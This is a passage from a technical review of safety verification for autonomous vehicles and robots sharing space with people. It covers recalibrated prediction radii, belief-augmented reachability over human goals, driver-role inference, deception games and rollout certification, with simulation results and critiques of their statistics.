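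The two methods differ when the radius has to grow. Binny and Dixit start with a radius of zero. If the first recordings give q = 1 metre, their average is 0.8 metres, which is less than the errors just measured, whereas the repaired update with κ = 0.25 would give 1.33 metres. Because their average can be too small, Binny and Dixit guarantee safety only at the fixed point, where recalibration no longer changes the radius.

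The simulated vehicles had to cross a circle and avoid one another. In the runs with two vehicles, only one used a radius, and the target was a miss rate of at most 15 per cent. In the runs with three, all of them used one, and the target was 10 per cent. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Vehicles | Method | Misses | Collisions | Successful runs |
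|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no radius | – | 43% | 57% |
| 2 | calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | recalibrated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | recalibrated, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| 3 | no radius | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| 3 | calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| 3 | recalibrated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | recalibrated, predictor retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

Calibrating only once made the radius so large with two vehicles that they sometimes blocked each other, and so small with three that they missed the target by a factor of four. The three vehicles still collided in only 2.3 per cent of cases, so the rates of misses and collisions can differ widely.

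Recalibration brought the miss rate close to the 10 per cent allowed in both cases, although 11.0 per cent is slightly above it. Retraining the prediction program on the new encounters worked better, probably because a program trained on the reactions can predict some of them.

The theory behind the method also assumes smooth changes, but in the distribution of people's paths rather than in each person's path. Individuals can switch abruptly, as long as the share who switch changes gradually. But a small change in that share can still make the radius jump. Suppose most pedestrians stray 0.3 metres from the prediction, while a few dash across and stray 2 metres, and the target is that at most 10 per cent stray beyond the radius. If 9 per cent dash, a radius of 0.3 metres is enough, but if a new plan raises the share to 11 per cent, the radius has to be 2 metres. Binny and Dixit assume that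 the radius never responds this strongly to a small change in the distribution.

For three vehicles without retraining, Binny and Dixit stopped after four rounds, when the radii were changing little, but in longer runs the radii started to move again. They conclude that the fixed point is unstable in this case, so the guarantee does not apply to a vehicle that keeps recalibrating.

The rounds before the fixed point have no guarantee either. In the experiment with two vehicles, 42.5 per cent of runs ended in a collision in the initial round, before the vehicle had a radius. The next round had no collisions, but in the round after that 6.5 per cent of runs ended in one, because the radius had shrunk too far. Such collisions harm no one in a simulator, but a team recalibrating among real pedestrians would have to prevent them by other means.

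## Learning the person's goal during the encounter

Recalibration uses recorded encounters to prepare for later ones, but a controller can also learn during a single encounter. If a pedestrian at the kerb turns towards the road, they probably want to cross, so the car can stop guarding against some other actions. The controller assigns a probability to each goal the person might have and updates these probabilities, called its belief, after every observation.

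A safety analysis should include the belief about the person's goal in the state, because the person's next steps will change the belief, and the belief determines which steps the analysis allows. A simpler analysis would ignore this feedback and compute the reachable set as if the present probabilities held until the end of the horizon.

### A pedestrian with two goals

Bansal and colleagues do this for a pedestrian who walks at a fixed speed towards one of two goals. The state consists of the pedestrian's two position coordinates and the probability p that they want the left goal. The pedestrian's heading is normally distributed around the direction of the true goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees.

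Suppose one goal lies 45 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the other 45 degrees to the right. Bayes' rule gives

new p = p · L₁ / (p · L₁ + (1 − p) · L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the probability densities of the observed heading under the left and right goals. For these two normal distributions, a heading u degrees to the left multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by exp(u/22.5). If the odds are even and the pedestrian heads 30 degrees left, the odds rise to 3.8 and p rises from 0.5 to 0.79.

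The analysis allows only headings whose overall density, p · L₁ + (1 − p) · L₂, reaches a cutoff. This table uses a cutoff of 0.2 per radian and shows the effect of two such steps to the left:

| Belief in the left goal | Allowed headings | Density of heading straight for the right goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 78° left to 78° right | 0.29 |
| 0.79 | 98° left to 30° right | 0.16 |
| 0.94 | 104° left to 19° right | 0.10 |

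Within these limits the method ignores probabilities and treats all headings alike, as with any bounded disturbance. It tracks each heading together with the belief that the heading produces. After one step to the left, for instance, the method excludes heading straight for the right goal but allows a heading 30 degrees right. That heading returns the belief to 0.5, which allows headings up to 78 degrees right again. The reachable set therefore includes a pedestrian who changes course in two stages, whereas an analysis with the belief fixed at 0.79 would omit the second stage.

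Bansal and colleagues work in continuous time, where the belief moves towards the result of Bayes' rule at a rate that depends on how often observations arrive. An extra term can represent people who change their minds. The robot plans by discarding the belief coordinate and avoiding all the positions that remain.

### When the true goal is not on the list

In simulation, these sets were much smaller than the full reachable set, which allows every heading. They were larger than the region predicted by a Bayesian method that tracks the probability of each pedestrian position.

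When the pedestrian walked to a third goal, midway between the two in the model, the robot using the Bayesian predictor collided with the pedestrian, and the robot using the belief-augmented set did not. The Bayesian model draws a new heading at every step, so deviations average out and the predicted positions cluster along the routes to the two known goals, with little probability in between. Walking straight ahead has a density of 0.31 whatever the belief, so the belief-augmented set, with a cutoff of 0.2, always includes it.

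Bansal and colleagues saw the same advantage when they repeated the comparison with a small wheeled robot and a human participant, whose position they measured 200 times a second. They describe individual runs but give no success rates. The third goal was also a favourable choice because it lay between the other two. Turning round has a density of about 0.006 in the two-goal example, so the set would miss a pedestrian whose unlisted goal is behind them.

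Even when the belief is wrong, the set is guaranteed to contain every position the person can reach through likely actions, provided that every action likely under the true goal also passes the cutoff under the belief. This condition can fail even when the belief gives both goals equal odds. With a cutoff of 0.2, a heading 100 degrees to the right has a density of 0.24 under the right goal but only 0.12 overall, so the analysis excludes it. Halving the cutoff fixes this, because at equal odds the overall density is at least half the density under either goal. But once the belief in the right goal has fallen to 0.06, the cutoff would have to be about 0.013, which would allow almost any heading.

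### How long the learning takes

A car that is uncertain about a driver's goal can guard against every goal for a while and then commit to a plan for the most likely one. Reachability can also determine how long the car should wait, by treating the controller's learning as the system and the person's actions as its input. The program searches for the actions that bring the controller's belief to a chosen level soonest, and for those that delay it longest.

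In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a pedestrian walks almost straight, but the robot starts out 90 per cent sure that they move at random. The robot takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90 per cent sure of the truth. A perfectly straight step is 25 times as likely from this pedestrian as from one who moves at random, so two separate observations of such a step would be enough. A step at the edge of what the analysis allows is only 1.9 times as likely, so seven would be needed.

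Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, apply the idea to a self-driving car that turns left at an intersection while an oncoming driver either turns or goes straight. They compare three plans in simulation. One guards against both possibilities throughout, another commits after a third of a second, and another commits after the longest time the learning could take. The table gives averages in metres, and a negative gap means that the cars overlap:

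| Plan | Starting belief | Distance left to the goal | Smallest gap between cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard throughout | not used | 6.88 | 0.73 |
| Commit after 0.33 s | correct | 5.13 | 0.19 |
| Commit after 0.33 s | wrong | 5.13 | −1.55 |
| Commit after 0.33 s | even | 6.10 | −0.76 |
| Commit after the longest learning time | correct | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| Commit after the longest learning time | wrong | 5.25 | 0.54 |
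| Commit after the longest learning time | even | 3.42 | 0.55 |

Waiting for the longest learning time made the car faster than guarding throughout and kept the average gap positive even with a wrong starting belief. But the gaps in the last three rows have standard deviations of about 0.8 metres, so these averages do not rule out collisions in some runs.

The longest learning time also depends on the requirement that, at every step, the simulated driver choose an action with a probability of at least 0.27 under their true goal. A driver free to do anything could keep the car uncertain about their goal for longer. Bajcsy and colleagues computed the most confusing path a pedestrian could take to a goal, which was a zigzag.

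Treating the rationality β as unknown, as in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), is one way to measure how soon a robot can detect that its model doesn't fit the person at all. If the person repeatedly does things to which the model assigns low probability, the belief shifts to low values of β, and the predictions spread out. Old observations gradually lose weight, so the robot can also regain confidence in the model.

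Bajcsy and colleagues computed the shortest possible time for this shift in a simulated bookshop, where the robot assumes that a person is walking to the door. Depending on where the person started, the robot needed between 0.9 and 2.7 seconds to become 90 per cent sure that the assumption was wrong. Detection was slowest in cramped corners, where someone avoiding the shelves moves in much the same way whether or not they are heading for the door. It also took longer if the robot started out confident in its model. Because these are best-case times, a planner has to keep the robot far enough from the person to avoid a collision for at least that long while the model is wrong.

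### Drivers who give way and drivers who do not

A self-driving car may not know whether another driver is willing to yield. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between followers, who adapt to the car's plan, and leaders, who expect the car to adapt to them. The car updates its belief about that driver's role by comparing the driver's recent accelerations with those predicted for each role under a learned reward.

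The program considers 200 ways the driver might accelerate or brake over the next two seconds. For each, it has a precomputed backward reachable set, which contains the states from which a driver behaving that way could force a collision. It combines these sets, starting with the most probable behaviour, until the behaviours covered have a total probability of 90 per cent. If the present state lies in the combined set, a safety controller takes over.

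Tian and colleagues replayed 15 recorded roundabout encounters, all of which had ended safely. The backward set for a driver who may do anything raised an alarm in all 15. A version that used predicted trajectories but no roles raised 9 alarms, and the negotiation-aware version raised 4. Because no encounter was dangerous, the test measures false alarms but not whether the smaller sets miss real danger.

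Combining the sets in this way also doesn't guarantee safety everywhere outside the combined set. There, the car can escape each behaviour taken separately, but the escapes may conflict. It might have to accelerate if the other driver slows down but brake if the other driver speeds up, and it does not yet know which kind of driver it faces.

In a follow-up, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, add an unknown β to the unknown role. When neither role explains the driver, β falls, every physically possible trajectory becomes about equally probable, and the car returns to guarding against all of them. The simulated roundabout shows the effect. The figures are the percentage of time steps in which the safety controller was in charge:

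| Simulated driver | Guarding against everything | With beliefs about role and β |
|---|---|---|
| follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| follows it with more noise | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| ignores the other car | 42.1 | 41.7 |

None of these tests produced a collision. When the experimenters removed β and kept the roles, the driver who ignored the car caused collisions in 25 per cent of encounters, because the program kept ruling out what this driver was doing. When they removed the roles and kept β, the safety controller had control 24.7 per cent of the time even with a driver who followed the model. A model of people who ignore the car never fits someone who reacts to it, so the car's confidence stayed low.

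This is good evidence for including a measure of fit, but weak evidence that collisions are rare, because each result comes from 20 encounters. Twenty runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, by the rollout test described for learned safe sets.

### An opponent who hides their type

The car in these studies guards against actions that seem plausible now, but does not account for how its belief about the other person will change. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes that change in the game that defines the safe set. The game's state combines the physical state with this belief. At each step, the other person may take any action that fits at least one type whose probability is above a cutoff. If a type's probability falls below the cutoff, the game excludes actions that fit only that type until the probability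 rises above it again.

In the main example, a car meets a person crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 m/s in either direction, and a rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction. The car updates its belief about which one it has met, using a normal distribution for each, centred on the middle of its velocity range. If the standard deviation is assumed to be 2 m/s, seeing the person cross at s m/s in the rider's direction multiplies the odds that they are a pedestrian by exp(2 − s).

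Suppose the odds start even and the cutoff is 0.2. After two steps at 1 m/s, the belief in "rider" falls to 0.12, so the car needs to guard only against speeds up to 2 m/s. But if the person alternates between 1 and 3 m/s, the belief moves between 0.27 and 0.5, and the car must stay ready for a dash at 8 m/s. An opponent in the game can therefore benefit from keeping the car uncertain. A real pedestrian who hesitates in the road can have the same effect without intending to deceive.

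The car can act to end the ambiguity. In one simulation, the person alternated between the two types of movement for over four seconds. The car then steered left, and to stay in its way, the person had to move in the direction that only a pedestrian can. This ruled out the rider, so the car turned right and passed in front of the person.

The car is safe from every state in the computed safe set if the game is solved exactly and the person never takes an action that fits only types below the cutoff. Hu and colleagues call the second condition the inference hypothesis. They tested the policy in a simplified game with five state variables, small enough to solve on a grid. In 1,000 trials where the hypothesis held, the belief-space policy had no failures and took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for a policy that always guarded against both types. When the person could use actions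 from types with a probability as low as 5 per cent, the belief-space policy failed in 3.3 per cent of trials, while the policy that guarded against both types still had no failures.

The complete version adds nine possible destinations and has 18 state variables: five for the car, two for the person, two for the probabilities of the types and nine for those of the destinations. Hu and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the solution. These are the percentages of 1,000 trials that ended in failure:

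| Simulated person | Guarding against all types | With beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| adversary who respects the inference hypothesis | 22.3 | 5.7 |
| adversary free to violate it | 8.1 | 36.4 |
| adversary trained without beliefs | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| noisy walker heading for a destination | 5.2 | 0.5 |

The second row shows the risk of narrowing the error bound. An adversary whose behaviour no longer has to look plausible can take the actions that the car has stopped guarding against.

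Much of the 22.3 per cent in the left-hand column probably comes from errors in the trained network, because an exact solution that guards against all types should not fail from a safe start, and on the grid it didn't. The comparison therefore does not show that ignoring beliefs is dangerous in itself. It shows more clearly that ignoring them causes delay. Even with the noisy walker, over half of the trials without beliefs ended in failure or ran out of time.

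### Certifying the belief-space filter

The networks only approximate the game, so the game's guarantee no longer applies. Hu therefore uses the rollout test to certify a safety filter for the same 18-dimensional task. Against an adversary, the filter with beliefs was safe in 94.3 per cent of 1,000 trials and completed the task in 99.8 per cent. A filter trained in the same way but without beliefs was safe in 77.7 per cent and completed the task in 37.6 per cent.

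"Completed" evidently means only that a run did not exceed ten seconds, since more runs were completed than were safe. The figures match the first row of the table above, apart from rounding. That study also counted runs that either failed or ran out of time (5.9 per cent with beliefs and 84.6 per cent without), so the car got past the person safely and on time in 94.1 per cent of trials with beliefs and 15.4 per cent without.

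The certified safety level of 97.34 per cent mentioned earlier comes from 20,000 rollouts that started where the network's estimate of V was at least 0.1. Hu also recorded whether the person ever did something outside the set of actions that the car considered possible:

| Inference during the run | Runs | Unsafe runs | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| always covered the person's action | 19,525 | 100 | 0.5% |
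| failed at least once | 475 | 338 | 71% |

Inference failed in only 2.4 per cent of runs, but these accounted for 77 per cent of the unsafe ones. Requiring a larger V at the start is an inefficient remedy because it also excludes many states where inference works well. Raising the minimum V from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the certified level to only 98.7 per cent.

Hu instead trained a classifier on a million simulated starts to predict whether inference would fail at any point in the run. It rejected 4.67 per cent of test starts and misclassified 0.92 per cent. Of 20,000 new rollouts from starts the classifier accepted, 107 were unsafe, which gives a certified level of 99.21 per cent. Inference had failed in 101 of the 107.

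The classifier seems to have removed unsafe runs even where inference held. These fell from 100 to 6, although the classifier rejects fewer than 5 per cent of starts. Many rejected starts were probably also difficult for other reasons, such as a person already being close to the car.

The higher figure does not apply to the rejected starts. Hu proposes that in these cases the system switch to a more cautious filter or hand control back, for example to a human driver. The system's safety then depends on that fallback. Giving a driver control with a pedestrian a few metres ahead could be more dangerous than leaving the filter on.

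### What the certificate assumes about people

Hu's certificate does not require the inference hypothesis to hold in every run, because the rollouts include failures of inference. But these failures occur only as often as the single trained adversary in the rollouts causes them. The earlier study's results for milder opponents support Hu's expectation that such opponents would cause fewer failures. The jump from 5.7 to 36.4 per cent shows how much worse a less constrained adversary can be.

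The guarantee also depends on the distribution of starting states, which now includes the car's initial beliefs. A real car might begin almost certain that people do not cross a motorway. Hu and colleagues tested a case in which the car initially assigned a probability of 0.92 to a destination that involved no crossing and 0.01 to each of the others. The car still avoided the person under the belief-space policy, but it collided under a policy that assumed the most probable type and under another that permanently discarded improbable types. This was a single run, so it does not show how often the belief-space policy would recover from a wrong initial belief.

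Hu also assumes that the filter's actions do not change the distribution of encounters, which is awkward for a filter that may steer towards one side to make a person reveal their type. The assumption does little harm in the simulation, because the rollouts use the same filter and responsive opponent as the system being certified. With real people, an engineer would have to collect new encounters after every change to the filter because of the distribution shift that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues study.

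The list of types remains the hardest assumption to check. A cyclist who crosses at 5 m/s against the rider's assumed direction fits neither the pedestrian's range of speeds nor the rider's, so updating the car's belief only moves probability between two wrong descriptions. Newer predictors share this limit. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) speeds up the calculation with graphics processors but still uses a finite list of goals and rationality levels. Including low values of β, as Tian and colleagues do, covers unlisted goals better than adding more destinations, if the car has time to detect the poor fit.

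An engineer can monitor the inference hypothesis on the road by recording each time a person acts outside the set the car considered possible. Frequent violations would show that the simulated opponent stayed within that set more than real people do. But a single violation may come too late for the car to respond, as the 71 per cent of unsafe runs suggests.

Tests against real people are still small. Wu and colleagues had a person play a touchdown game against their four-legged robot, whose filter guards against the worst case and uses no beliefs. The robot completed eight of ten rounds as attacker and nine of ten as defender without falling, leaving the field or being at fault in a collision. With so few rounds, its true success rate as attacker could be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent.
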